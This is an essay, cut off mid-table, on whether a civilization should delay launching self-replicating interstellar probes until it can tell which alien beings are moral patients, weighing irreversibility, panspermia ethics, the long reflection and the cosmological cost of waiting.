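# Should autonomous interstellar expansion wait until we know which alien beings matter morally?

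## Self-directing probes, moral patients and launches that cannot be recalled

A self-copying probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another star and builds more probes there from local material. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, because the idea draws on his theory of self-replicating machines. Such a probe would normally also be self-directing, making its own decisions at its destination because instructions from home would take years to arrive. Expansion occurs when these probes take and use the star systems they reach, rather than merely visiting them. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, described it as a "colonising wave" across the galaxy and held that the makers must take responsibility for what their probes do.

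Part of that responsibility concerns whatever already lives at the destination. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged for its own sake, regardless of what it can do for others, and patienthood is that status. A civilization may become able to launch self-copying probes well before it knows which alien beings, if any, are moral patients. Some writers have argued that it should wait to launch them until it knows.

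### How a self-copying probe would work

According to Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, a self-replicating probe must navigate to a body with usable material, land, harvest the material, generate enough power to process it, manufacture its own components from it, take off again and send data home. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, had sketched a far larger machine and estimated that each generation would take about 1,000 years, given a roughly tenfold improvement in the space and manufacturing technology of his day. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, describes his design as a fusion-powered craft that devotes half its payload to equipment for building a new probe every 500 years.

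*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) proposes a collection of several types of robots and probes that can together reproduce the whole collection, rather than a single device that divides like a bacterium. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), the main challenge for the controlling software is to adapt the probe's design to the resources available in a given star system.

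If probes can copy themselves, a single launch can spread much faster because each star reached becomes a new starting point. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated this in a box of 200,000 stars. Each probe that reached a star released one exact replica, and parent and replica then flew on to different unvisited stars. At roughly the speed of Voyager 1, a lone probe under its own power needed about 10 billion years to visit the whole box, whereas the copying fleet needed 5 to 10 million years. The model optimistically assumes that copying takes no extra time and never goes wrong. It also assumes that every probe knows at once where all the others are going, which Nicholson and Forgan call unrealistic.

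An illustrative calculation can include the copying time. If probes hop a distance *d* at speed *v* and then pause for a time *T* to build copies, the front advances at *d*/(*d*/*v* + *T*). With hops of 5 light-years, a tenth of the speed of light and Freitas's 1,000 years for copying, each step lasts 1,050 years. The front then moves at about 0.5 per cent of light speed and crosses 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, in 21 million years. With the 500-year figure, the crossing takes 11 million years. The probes spend most of that time building copies, so faster ships would shorten the crossing only slightly. Thirty-seven doublings turn one probe into more than 100 billion, about one for every star in the galaxy. Both crossing times fall within the range of 4 million to 300 million years that Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar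 Transportation Bandwidth*, takes from earlier studies.

### Where the technology stands

Nobody has built a self-copying (von Neumann) probe, and writers disagree about how far off one is. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the engineer Ellery calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) calls a von Neumann probe "far beyond our capabilities". The hardware so far fits the second description better. *Cosmic Clue*, a Planetary Perspectives newsletter article on Ellery's work, reports that his group has extracted aluminium from simulated lunar soil and 3D-printed it into functional parts. This is a real step, but it is a long way from a machine that also makes its own electronics.

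Borgue and Hein's design avoids the electronics problem by carrying microchips from home. Their probe, which weighs less than 100 kilograms, would copy about 70 per cent of its own mass. It would have to stop copying when the chips ran out, so it could not start an indefinite expansion by itself. They named artificial intelligence as the main limit on more ambitious designs, because the systems of 2020 could not run mines and factories unaided. That part of their assessment has probably aged fastest. Expansion may not require full copying. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that partial replication, local repair, scavenging and spare parts would be enough, with mature bases occasionally sending out new probes.

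Reaching another star is a separate problem. The nearest, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away, and Voyager 1 would need over 70,000 years to cover that distance, according to Beckstead's feasibility review for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016, was the best-known attempt to make the trip faster. Its ground-based lasers would push a craft about as heavy as a paperclip, attached to a thin sail, to 20 per cent of the speed of light. It would fly past the Alpha Centauri system about two decades later.

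Starshot is now on hold, according to an e-mail from its executive director, Pete Worden, quoted in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. The article also reports that most of the $100 million Milner had pledged seems never to have arrived. Benford, who led the sail team for several years, disputes the magazine's account in *Starshot is a Success Part I* (2026). He writes that the project was not cancelled but paused in 2024 to restructure and seek broader support, and that its first phase met its goal of looking for fatal obstacles and finding credible ways round them. The two accounts differ less about the state of the technology than about whether to call the project a failure. Benford puts the results at technology readiness level 2, meaning concepts that still await experimental proof.

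Smaller efforts continue. Universe Today's *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* reports that Cornell engineers have deployed two lightsail experiments from the International Space Station. A non-profit group hopes to launch a probe by the end of 2029 that would pass Alpha Centauri after about 80,000 years, according to *Fermi Explorer aims to launch its first probe to Alpha Centauri*, an article in the retailer Digitec's magazine.

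None of these craft would stop or copy itself. A Starshot craft would be a scout, a probe that observes and reports but does not copy itself, build or take resources. A probe that builds has to brake first, which takes a lot of energy. Beckstead cites an estimate by the novelist Charles Stross that accelerating a two-tonne craft to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 10<sup>18</sup> joules, about a day of humanity's energy production, and that slowing it down takes as much.

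### What makes something a moral patient

Something is a moral patient if an action can be wrong because of what it does to that thing. A fossil may deserve protection because scientists could learn from it, but nobody wrongs the fossil by breaking it. The same would be true of an alien microbe that mattered only as a specimen. Philosophers disagree about what a being needs to be a moral patient.

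Perhaps the most widely held ground for moral concern is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. Peter Singer defended this ground in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that if a being can neither suffer nor enjoy anything, there is nothing to take into account. Biocentrists think that being alive is enough. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own, which others can promote or damage whether or not the organism feels anything. Other philosophers look to interests or agency. On their view, a thing counts if it has aims, acts on them and can fare better or worse by them, and on some versions it need not feel anything or be made of living cells. A narrower position gives intrinsic value only to reasoning beings. An essay on "astroethics" from Scientific American's former blog network calls this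 position ratiocentric.

These grounds lead to similar conclusions about humans but different ones about stranger candidates. Suppose a probe finds an ocean floor covered from pole to pole by one continuous microbial mat. Chemical pulses take several weeks to cross it. When an eruption kills one region, distant regions change their growth in ways that speed repair, and they do this faster after the tenth eruption than after the first.

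For a biocentrist, the mat counts because it is alive, even if its pulses carry no information. Someone who relies on agency would focus on the pulses to learn whether the mat pursues an aim when it repairs itself or merely returns to balance, as a thermostat does. On the sentience view, the mat counts only if it has experiences, and no agreed theory connects this kind of signalling with experience. A ratiocentrist would want evidence of reasoning and would probably not find it in faster regrowth. The number of possible victims is also unclear. A probe that scraped the ocean floor clean might wrong nobody, one planet-sized being, or a vast number of separate cells.

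Existing practice gives little help. Planetary protection, the international rules that limit contamination of other worlds by spacecraft, shields any microbes that might live there. The Scientific American essay treats this as a kind of biocentric ethic, which is a charitable reading because the rules also keep other worlds clean for scientists to study. The essay concedes that the ethic is inconsistent, since people readily exterminate harmful microbes on Earth, and warns that no guidance exists for what to do if someone finds microbes elsewhere.

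### Why a launch is hard to reverse

Suppose the makers conclude, after the probes have gone, that the mat was a moral patient. News from Proxima Centauri takes 4.2 years to reach them, and their answer takes as long again. From 1,000 light-years away, the exchange takes 2,000 years. If each probe copied itself once every 500 years, one probe would become sixteen in that time, after four generations. Radio signals travel faster than the probes, so the makers have some time to send corrections, but a correction works only if every descendant still receives and follows it. Someone must also be there to send it, and Wiley points out that self-copying probes can continue their mission even if the society that built them dies.

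Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether the probes' descendants would stay compliant. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that a copying error might remove the limits on reproduction and produce a technological cancer, which would keep turning the galaxy's matter into probes. Frank Tipler had already conceded the danger but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can design safeguards in advance. Wiley supports Tipler by comparing the around 100 billion copyings needed to explore the galaxy with the about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a human lifetime, which often produce no cancer. Nicholson and Forgan reject the comparison because each probe would itself contain many components analogous to cells, along with complex software.

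They seem to be right about that, though Wiley has a better argument, which does not depend on biology. Computers already copy enormous amounts of data with almost no undetected errors, so runaway reproduction may be avoidable. This does not show that a mistake about patienthood is avoidable too, because error checking preserves whatever the makers wrote and would carry a mistaken test for moral patients to every star as accurately as a sound one.

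Harm at the destination can also outlast any recall. A civilization might withdraw its machines from a planet, but it could not restore a biosphere they had destroyed, because it would lack a complete record of the organisms and how they depended on one another, and it could not rerun the evolution that produced them. If the organisms were moral patients, even a perfect reconstruction would not undo the wrong, because the new organisms would not be the ones that died.

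### Three kinds of ignorance

A civilization might not know what makes a being matter morally. A science of consciousness could inform this philosophical question, but observation alone will not answer it. Two people could agree on every chemical fact about the mat and still disagree about whether destroying it wrongs anyone.

It might also not know what is out there, though telescopes and scouts do help with this, if slowly. McInnes (2026), in *Interstellar Travel May Soon Be Within Reach*, describes LHS 1140b, a rocky planet 48 light-years away in its star's habitable zone, where surface water could stay liquid. Astronomers have detected helium escaping from its upper atmosphere but do not yet know whether there is water lower down, let alone life. The planet is close by galactic standards, and an expanding front would reach a great many worlds that nobody had examined even this well.

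It also might not know whether a machine would apply the right criteria correctly. Even if the makers have settled on sentience and written down their patienthood criteria, the tests a probe or its makers use to decide whether something is a moral patient, the probe still has to translate a word like "suffering" into measurements on a chemistry its makers have never seen. It could easily log the mat as a mineral film. Testing the first probe before launch would not fully show how its descendants would apply the criteria. If probes adapt their design to local resources, as *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* predicts, or belong to the special class it mentions that improves with each generation, the machine that meets the mat may differ considerably from the one that passed the test. Ellery asks for an "ethical AI" that is capable enough to run the probe but constrained from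 doing harm. Such a constraint is only as good as its account of who can be harmed, so the makers would still have to answer the philosophical question.

How much each kind of ignorance matters depends on the others. If the systems within reach hold nothing that could be a moral patient on any view, a civilization could launch probes with badly confused criteria and still wrong nobody at the destination. But if those systems hold many things like the mat, even a civilization with a complete catalogue of them would not know which ones its probes should leave alone.

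## What the argument for delay says and who has made it

The argument for delay treats this ignorance as a reason to keep the probes at home for now. It has six premises:

1. The patienthood criteria a civilization has today may miss real moral patients.
2. Launching self-directing, self-copying probes commits a whole region of space to the criteria aboard.
3. Wrong criteria, applied across that region, would do great harm.
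4. Waiting would improve the criteria.
5. Waiting would cost less than the harm it averts.
6. Nobody else would launch in the meantime with worse criteria.

The conclusion is that the civilization should wait.

The microbial mat makes the first premise plausible, and the time any correction from home would take supports the second. The third depends on how much life is out there. Opponents of delay mostly attack the other three. Some argue that waiting would sacrifice too much (against premise 5), often starting from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the opportunity cost of delayed technology. Others reply that a less scrupulous rival would take the region first (against premise 6). Still others doubt that waiting would teach anyone much about patienthood (against premise 4), either because philosophers do not converge or because the evidence they need is at the destination.

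An illustrative calculation shows how these objections interact. Let *H* be the harm that wrong criteria would do across the region, *p* the chance that today's criteria are wrong, *q* the chance that they would still be wrong after the wait, and *C* the loss from waiting. Waiting is better if (*p* − *q*)*H* is greater than *C*. If *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, waiting reduces the expected harm by a fifth of *H*. If we learn nothing by waiting, *p* equals *q* and the left side is zero, however large *H* is. Now suppose there is an even chance that a rival launches during the wait with criteria that are 50 per cent likely to be wrong, and that an immediate launch would have kept the rival out. The chance of wrong criteria after waiting is then half of 10 per cent plus half of 50 per cent, or 30 per cent. This is the same as the chance without waiting, so waiting has no benefit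 even before *C* is subtracted.

Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because the premises compare only launching with waiting, and a civilization has other choices. It could send scouts, send builders only to systems that look dead, or give its probes criteria so cautious that they leave alone anything whose moral status is in doubt. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that no such alternative is better than waiting, which the other six do not support. The premises also justify waiting only as long as the criteria keep improving enough to be worth the delay, not necessarily until the civilization knows which beings matter.

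### A moratorium on seeding planets

The closest published argument concerns microbes rather than machines. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia (deliberately sending microbes to start life on other worlds). According to Centauri Dreams, they think the craft could be just a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores, with a heat-driven opening mechanism and no electronics. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, a short summary of the work, Sandberg expects that small nations or wealthy individuals will soon be able to afford such a mission.

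Soryl and Sandberg start from two theories of value. For a biocentrist, a living planet is better than a dead one, and seeding other planets with microbes also protects life against extinction on Earth. A welfarist cares only about how well lives go for those who live them, so the microbes do not matter, but it does matter what happens to the animals that might evolve from them over billions of years. Natural selection works through predation, starvation and parasites, and most of the animals it produces may die before they grow up. If the seeded planets followed Earth's course, a launch could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, which Soryl and Sandberg call an S-risk.

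They argue that nobody can yet predict whether this would happen, that the results may be irreversible, and that no global arrangement governs who may launch. They would therefore halt even the development of the technology until there is a clear strategy for using it without that risk. They also want the pause to give people time to debate, so that nobody goes ahead without widespread agreement.

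Sandberg writes that one of the two authors, he or Soryl, leans towards biocentrism and the other towards welfarism, without saying which is which. They could agree on a pause because they took uncertainty about values into account, and probably also because the two theories differ so much on how bad a pause would be. For a biocentrist, waiting a century postpones a benefit that would last for billions of years, while for a welfarist, a bad launch could be a disaster that lasts just as long. Anyone who gives both theories some weight therefore has a reason to pause, provided that the pause ends. Soryl and Sandberg calculate that cosmic expansion carries three galaxies out of reach every year, and with them about a billion potentially habitable planets, so Sandberg warns against waiting too long.

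Much of this applies to self-copying probes, including the uncertainty, the irreversibility and the lack of coordination, but the possible victims are different. Soryl and Sandberg worry mainly about whether the beings that the mission would create would have good lives. Few people doubt that an animal in pain is a moral patient. The argument for delay concerns beings that already exist and may not be moral patients at all. Better forecasts of how evolution unfolds would help with the first problem but would do little to settle whether the mat is a moral patient.

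A biocentrist has a strong reason to seed dead planets, but an equally strong reason to stop machines from stripping a living one, even if nothing on it can feel. Biocentrism therefore supports restraint more readily than welfarism does where life already exists. The compromise between the two theories was about lifeless planets, so it can't be applied unchanged to living ones.

The reviewer at Centauri Dreams doubts that the prospect of suffering would stop anyone who seriously wanted to seed planets, since all life involves suffering and people still choose to live. This is a weak reply, because a person being glad to be alive doesn't show that life is worth living for an animal that starves soon after hatching. The reviewer does accept a different reason to stop, which is that if life turns out to be common around other stars, people should leave those ecosystems to their own destiny.

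### Native life and the conditions for seeding

In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, the philosopher Sivula (2022) gives native life a larger role in his argument. He first argues that humanity has a prima facie duty to spread life, meaning a duty that holds unless something outweighs it. In his view, life is valuable in itself and may be rare in the galaxy. Earth can support it for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while planets of other stars could support it for much longer, and a catastrophe could destroy humanity before it sends life elsewhere.

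The right choice under moral uncertainty can depend heavily on which views someone considers. Sivula first considers the views that more life is always better, that extra life adds less and less value, and that it adds none. None of these views makes creating life wrong, so the worst outcome is wasted money, and uncertainty among them seems to strengthen the case for seeding planets with life. The result changes when Sivula adds the possibility that seeded planets would contain more suffering than happiness, because on that view seeding is a catastrophe. A civilization that left out the right theory of which beings matter morally could follow the same procedure carefully and still decide to launch.

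Sivula also discusses the danger that microbes from Earth might infect or compete with native organisms, much as foxes and rabbits have damaged Australia's ecology. He concludes that humanity should hold off on seeding for now. The case for seeding would become robust if people were sufficiently confident that life is rare in the galaxy, that the microbes would not seriously threaten life elsewhere, and that suffering would probably not dominate on the seeded planets. In his dissertation, *Essays in space ethics* (2025), he still finds compelling reasons to seed but argues for caution about biological contamination.

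Sivula considers the danger to native life the easier of the two problems. A mission could choose newly formed planets, or habitable planets that have oxygen but are probably sterile. A probe could also look for traces of life as it approached and abort if it found any. In *Space ethics to test directed panspermia*, Makukov and shCherbak (2014) also exclude any planet with biosignatures, the measurable signs of life. They concede that this is insufficient and prefer to seed collapsing gas clouds where stars are still forming.

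Native life looks like a harder problem for self-copying probes than for seeding missions. A seeding mission needs only a few good targets, so it can skip anything doubtful. An expanding front reaches system after system, and at each one a probe has to decide what it may take. Sivula's aborting probe is already a self-directing probe with crude criteria for moral patienthood. If it looked only for familiar biosignatures, it might miss the mat. A rule to leave alone anything that might be alive would spare the mat without requiring a theory of its interests, as long as the probe recognised the mat as possibly living. The rule would fail only for moral patients that the probe did not recognise this way. How often that would happen is unknown, but the rule is a serious alternative to waiting.

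### Reflecting first, and surviving long enough to do it

Although Earth will stay habitable for a long time, Sivula argues that waiting is risky because humanity may not last. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity will not survive the next century. As an illustration, if the same risk applied in every century, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. It would have about one chance in 83 million of lasting 10,000 years, so a civilization that planned to wait that long would almost certainly die out before launching anything.

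If a civilization dies out before it launches, whether that counts against waiting depends on what the launch was for. If expansion would have done great good, the lost chance counts against waiting. But a civilization that dies at home does no harm to the mat, and its death counts against waiting only if expansion would have prevented it.

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill deal with the danger by putting safety first. *what is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's strategy from his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then enter a long reflection, a period for working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, and only afterwards set about achieving its potential. A description of the long reflection in the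 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, gives an attempt to spread to the stars as its example of such a step (quoted in MichaelA 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

The proposed length of the reflection varies widely. The forum's article *Long reflection* attributes "centuries (or more)" to Ord. In one interview that MichaelA collects, MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he suggests perhaps a million years. These figures seem to indicate scale more than a schedule. According to the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has explained that he did not intend an exact proposal. The essay rejects a 1,000-year freeze on progress as unworkable but still calls for reflection before anyone spreads across the cosmos.

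MacAskill's main reason is the record of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. People today probably hold views that will look just as bad. This is good evidence that current criteria for moral patienthood may be wrong, but weaker evidence that waiting would correct them. People did come to see that Aristotle was wrong, but the people he misjudged could speak, argue and rebel. The mat can't do any of these things, so people would have to discover a mistake about its moral status on their own.

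The long reflection also covers much more than the argument for delay requires. It addresses everything of value, whereas a civilization deciding about probes could stop once it had good enough criteria for moral patienthood. It also assumes that nobody launches probes in the meantime, which premise 6 has to establish.

Lukas Gloor, whose discussion MichaelA also reproduces, identifies a further weakness. Defenders of reflection appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Gloor argues that its size depends on who will eventually choose. If careful, compassionate people are in charge, they will avoid most of the bad outcomes anyway. He thinks it more likely that things go wrong by accident, passing a point of no return before such people have control. Applied to probes, this means that even a century of excellent philosophy would not help the mat if the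 people who finally launch ignored its conclusions. Premise 4 therefore has to include a political claim, that those who launch will use the improved criteria. Others reject the whole proposal, including the economist Robin Hanson in a 2021 essay that the *Long Reflection Reading List* places among the criticisms.

Staying at home might even slow the learning. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) argues that interstellar exploration would stimulate moral philosophy, for instance by forcing environmental ethics to deal with the contents of other planetary systems. That seems right, but it supports exploration rather than expansion, since scouts could provide the stimulus without taking any planets.

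### Whether a civilization needs to expand

How much would be lost by waiting depends partly on why anyone would want to expand. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues that advanced civilizations would have little reason to expand. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays near home and uses its resources more efficiently. The urge to fill every niche comes from natural selection, and he expects it to fade among beings that no longer reproduce biologically. He also does not expect a need for energy to force them to expand. Fusion in stars turns less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy, and he points to a source at least ten times as large in the gravitational fields of dead stars.

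Ćirković mostly predicts how civilizations will behave, but one section of his paper is about the ethics of colonization. He thinks colonizers would almost inevitably replace native ecosystems with imported ones. Reserves might save some species, but the habitat as a whole would be lost. He concedes that this might be excusable if survival depended on it, but argues that survival does not require an empire as long as a city-state is possible. He would permit extremely small research probes if they could be made contamination-proof.

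This is a case against expansion altogether, and better patienthood criteria would not necessarily overturn it. It also assumes that alien biospheres have moral claims, which the argument for delay leaves open. If Ćirković's prediction were correct, it would support both premises 5 and 6, since a civilization with no need to expand loses little by waiting and has few rivals. But it concerns the motives of beings nobody has met, and a single exception would be enough to start a wave of self-copying probes.

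About a decade later, Ćirković defended space settlement against Phil Torres. Torres had argued in 2018 that people who spread through space would diverge into many species with different cultures and politics, and that these species would live in perpetual fear and conflict. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković replies that aggression is a legacy of natural selection that later forms of life would leave behind, that interstellar distances would give defenders an overwhelming advantage, and that descendants who stayed on Earth would diverge as well. His larger fear is that people will take sceptical arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space, leaving humanity exposed to catastrophes on one planet.

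Neither of them is mainly concerned with whether aliens are moral patients, since the victims Torres worries about are humanity's own descendants. Ćirković's reply still matters here because he argues that abstaining would leave the galaxy's resources to other intelligent species, who would fill it with their own values and might inflict more suffering than humans would. This is a powerful objection to giving up expansion for ever, but it works against a temporary delay only if another species is likely to arrive during the wait. Ćirković also concedes in a footnote, crediting the researcher Seth Baum, that a peaceful galaxy under a superior alien morality might be highly desirable to anyone who does not put humanity first. This is why Premise 6 is about rivals with worse criteria.

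The survival argument gives less support to interstellar expansion than it first appears to. Ćirković complains that Torres lumps together settlement of the Solar System, the galaxy and other galaxies, and says the most problematic aspects belong to the distant galactic future. Humanity could therefore get much of the protection he wants by settling its own system, while holding back the probes that would carry its criteria for moral patienthood to other stars.

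### If spreading life is a duty

Some writers think that delay would itself be a moral failure. Mautner (2009), in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, argues that belonging to life gives humans the purpose of safeguarding and propagating it. He calls an ethic that always seeks to expand life "panbiotic". The Lifeboat Foundation's profile, *Professor Michael N. Mautner*, quotes him as saying that people have a "moral obligation to plan for the propagation of life". In *Seeding the Universe with Life* (2005), he argued that people could begin within this century by using solar sails to send microbes towards young stars. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Greening the Universe* presents a related vision, in which human civilization spreads flourishing ecosystems across the cosmos. It bases the value of living beings partly on the webs of evolution and ecology that connect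 them.

If there is such a duty, a civilization that waits is failing in an obligation as well as forgoing a benefit. It is doubtful, however, that belonging to life gives humans a purpose. Humans also belong to the class of things that eat other organisms, and it does not follow that they ought to eat more of them. Sivula has a better argument for a similar conclusion. He imagines the last person on Earth, who could save some fragments of life from extinction with a fair amount of effort but decides not to bother. Many people feel that this would be wrong, even though no human would be left to suffer from it. The example supports saving life from disappearing altogether, but it does not show that every suitable planet should have life or that a delay of a few centuries would be wrong.

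A duty to spread life also gives little support to self-copying probes. Machines that turn asteroids into more machines do not fulfil that duty unless they carry organisms, and on inhabited worlds, respect for life would count against them. Mautner's criteria illustrate the danger in premise 1. His biotic ethics values the basic patterns of organic gene and protein life. Taken literally, this would exclude an organism with a different chemistry, no matter how much it could feel.

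### What autonomy adds

The passengers on a crewed ship would have no better theory of moral patienthood than the makers of a probe. They might be worse judges, because settlers who need the ocean floor have a motive to dismiss whatever lives there as slime. Living close to other beings doesn't ensure good judgment about them, since Aristotle misjudged people he lived among. Sending people would also create another moral problem because, as *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* points out, a slow ship might confine several generations of them. Sending a crew therefore does little to weaken the first premise.

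Autonomy matters more for the second premise, about commitment. A crew can arrive with the question still open, argue about it, and change its mind after watching the mat recover from an eruption. The makers of a probe must either settle the criteria before launch or leave the probe to work them out. MacAskill warns against the second course in the interviews that MichaelA quotes, though he is talking about AI systems that run an economy. He says it would be reckless to tell them to find out what is right and then do it, because that would close off humanity's options. He would have AI systems supply arguments while people make the judgements, or have people hand over the decisions very gradually. A probe could hardly refer each doubtful case to people at home, because of the signal delay.

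Copying adds a different problem, because identical probes would all make the same mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds with something like the mat on them, and any given judgement has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. A thousand crews that judged independently would ruin about 300 worlds. Probes with identical criteria would have a 70 per cent chance of ruining none and a 30 per cent chance of ruining all 1,000. The expected loss is 300 worlds in both cases, but the crews have a better chance of reducing it, because those that recognised a moral patient could warn the others. If the probes were wrong, none of them would raise the alarm. Real crews would share many prejudices, though, and probes that learned from what they found and told one another about it would behave more like the crews in the example.

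## Working out what a delay costs in lost resources

According to premise 5, the loss from waiting is smaller than the harm it prevents. While a civilization keeps its probes at home, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach as space expands, and stars burn without anyone using their energy. The civilization may also die out before it launches anything, which could be far worse than both of these losses combined.

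### Galaxies out of reach and stars burning unused

On the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies that gravity does not hold together move apart ever faster. Light that leaves Earth today will therefore never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. Since no probe can outrun light, this is also the outer limit of the reachable universe, the region that a probe launched now could reach. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. Most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

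The boundary closes in by about one light-year every year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. That is three galaxies a year, a figure Soryl and Sandberg also mention. Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the loss at about 160 billion stars a year, or about 5,000 a second. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years loses about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies and a billion years about 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, would remain within reach.

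Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the volume, but the proportion lost to delay is about the same at any speed between 2 and 100 per cent of light speed. Copying time, which would take up most of the time needed to cross our own galaxy, hardly matters between galaxies. A probe at a tenth of light speed would need 10 million years to cross a gap of a million light-years, and a 1,000-year stop to build copies would add almost nothing.

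A civilization that plans to stay in the Milky Way loses nothing to the expansion of space, because gravity holds the galaxy together, but it does lose starlight while it waits. A star like the Sun, for example, shines for about 10 billion years, so each year of delay wastes about one part in 10 billion of its light. Ord thinks even this loss may be unimportant, because stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. Nobody knows how to build a power station that works this way, but the loss is small even without one. Adding all the wasted starlight to the lost galaxies would only raise the yearly loss from about 2 parts in 10 billion to 3.

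Some of the energy might do more computing if it were used later. Computers need less energy to erase information when their surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that, if temperature were the only limit, the same energy could do a trillion times as much computing 500 billion years from now as it can today. He notes that physicists have questioned this strategy. Even if it works, it is a reason to save fuel rather than to launch late, because the probes would still have to reach the fuel before it receded out of reach or burned.

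These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. If it weakened enough, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies a probe could reach, and waiting would forfeit fewer resources. If it grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilization that waited might run out of time. When Ord wrote, measurements agreed with constant dark energy to within about 10 per cent but could not rule out the alternatives.

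### Why Bostrom ranks safety above speed

Even a tiny fraction of the universe could support an enormous number of lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives go unlived for each second that we delay colonizing the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies and clusters that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A computer using the resources of one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>, so the supercluster could support about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated human minds at once. If each mind lived for a century, 10<sup>38</sup> lives would go unlived for every century of delay, or about 10<sup>29</sup> a second. Bostrom's more conservative estimate, which assumed 10 billion biological humans around each star, was still more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives a second.

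Despite the size of these losses, Bostrom gives reducing existential risk priority over starting colonization sooner. Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the start of colonization by only years or decades. He estimates that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On Ord's figures, it would be worth about 50 million years, the time the expansion of space takes to put 1 per cent of the affectable universe out of reach.

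If the supercluster's stars stayed usable for 10 billion years, they could support about 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> simulated lives. Each second of delay would lose about one part in 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> of that total. A change that makes the whole expansion slightly better or more likely affects all those lives, so it can easily outweigh the loss from a great many seconds of delay.

Bostrom uses "safety" to mean the probability that colonization will eventually happen, but the argument for delay is about what the probes would do to others when they arrived. Ord's comparison also covers those effects. He writes that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved what the civilization accomplished in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Better criteria for moral patienthood would be an improvement of this kind. He likewise argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is too slow to justify "a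 grand strategy of haste".

### A break-even test

The earlier comparison of the harm averted with the loss from waiting can be extended to show how long a wait is worthwhile. Besides the length of the wait in years, *T*, it needs five quantities:

- *p*, as before, is the chance that the present criteria are seriously wrong.
- *q* is now the chance that waiting corrects them if they are wrong.
- *L* is the share of the expansion's value that is lost if they stay wrong.
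- *d* is the share of resources lost in each year of waiting.
- *r* is the yearly extinction risk that launching would remove.

Let an expansion that starts today with sound criteria be worth 1. Launching today with the present criteria is then worth 1 − *pL* on average. After a wait of *T* years, a share (1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup> of the resources remains, the civilization has a chance (1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> of having survived the danger that launching would have removed, and the chance of wrong criteria has fallen to *p*(1 − *q*). Waiting is therefore better if

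(1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup> × (1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> × (1 − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*) > 1 − *pL*

When the losses are small, this is roughly the same as

*pqL* > (*d* + *r*)*T*

The left side is the expected gain from better criteria, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting. The test leaves out anything competitors might take during the wait.

Ord's one part in 5 billion gives *d* = 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The table compares the resulting loss with the chance of dying out before launch for two illustrative values of *r*. The higher value comes from assuming that launching would remove all of the one-in-six risk per century that Ord estimates. That assumption is certainly too pessimistic.

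| Length of wait | Resources lost | Chance of dying out if *r* = 10<sup>−5</sup> a year | Chance of dying out if *r* is one in six a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 0.1% | 17% |
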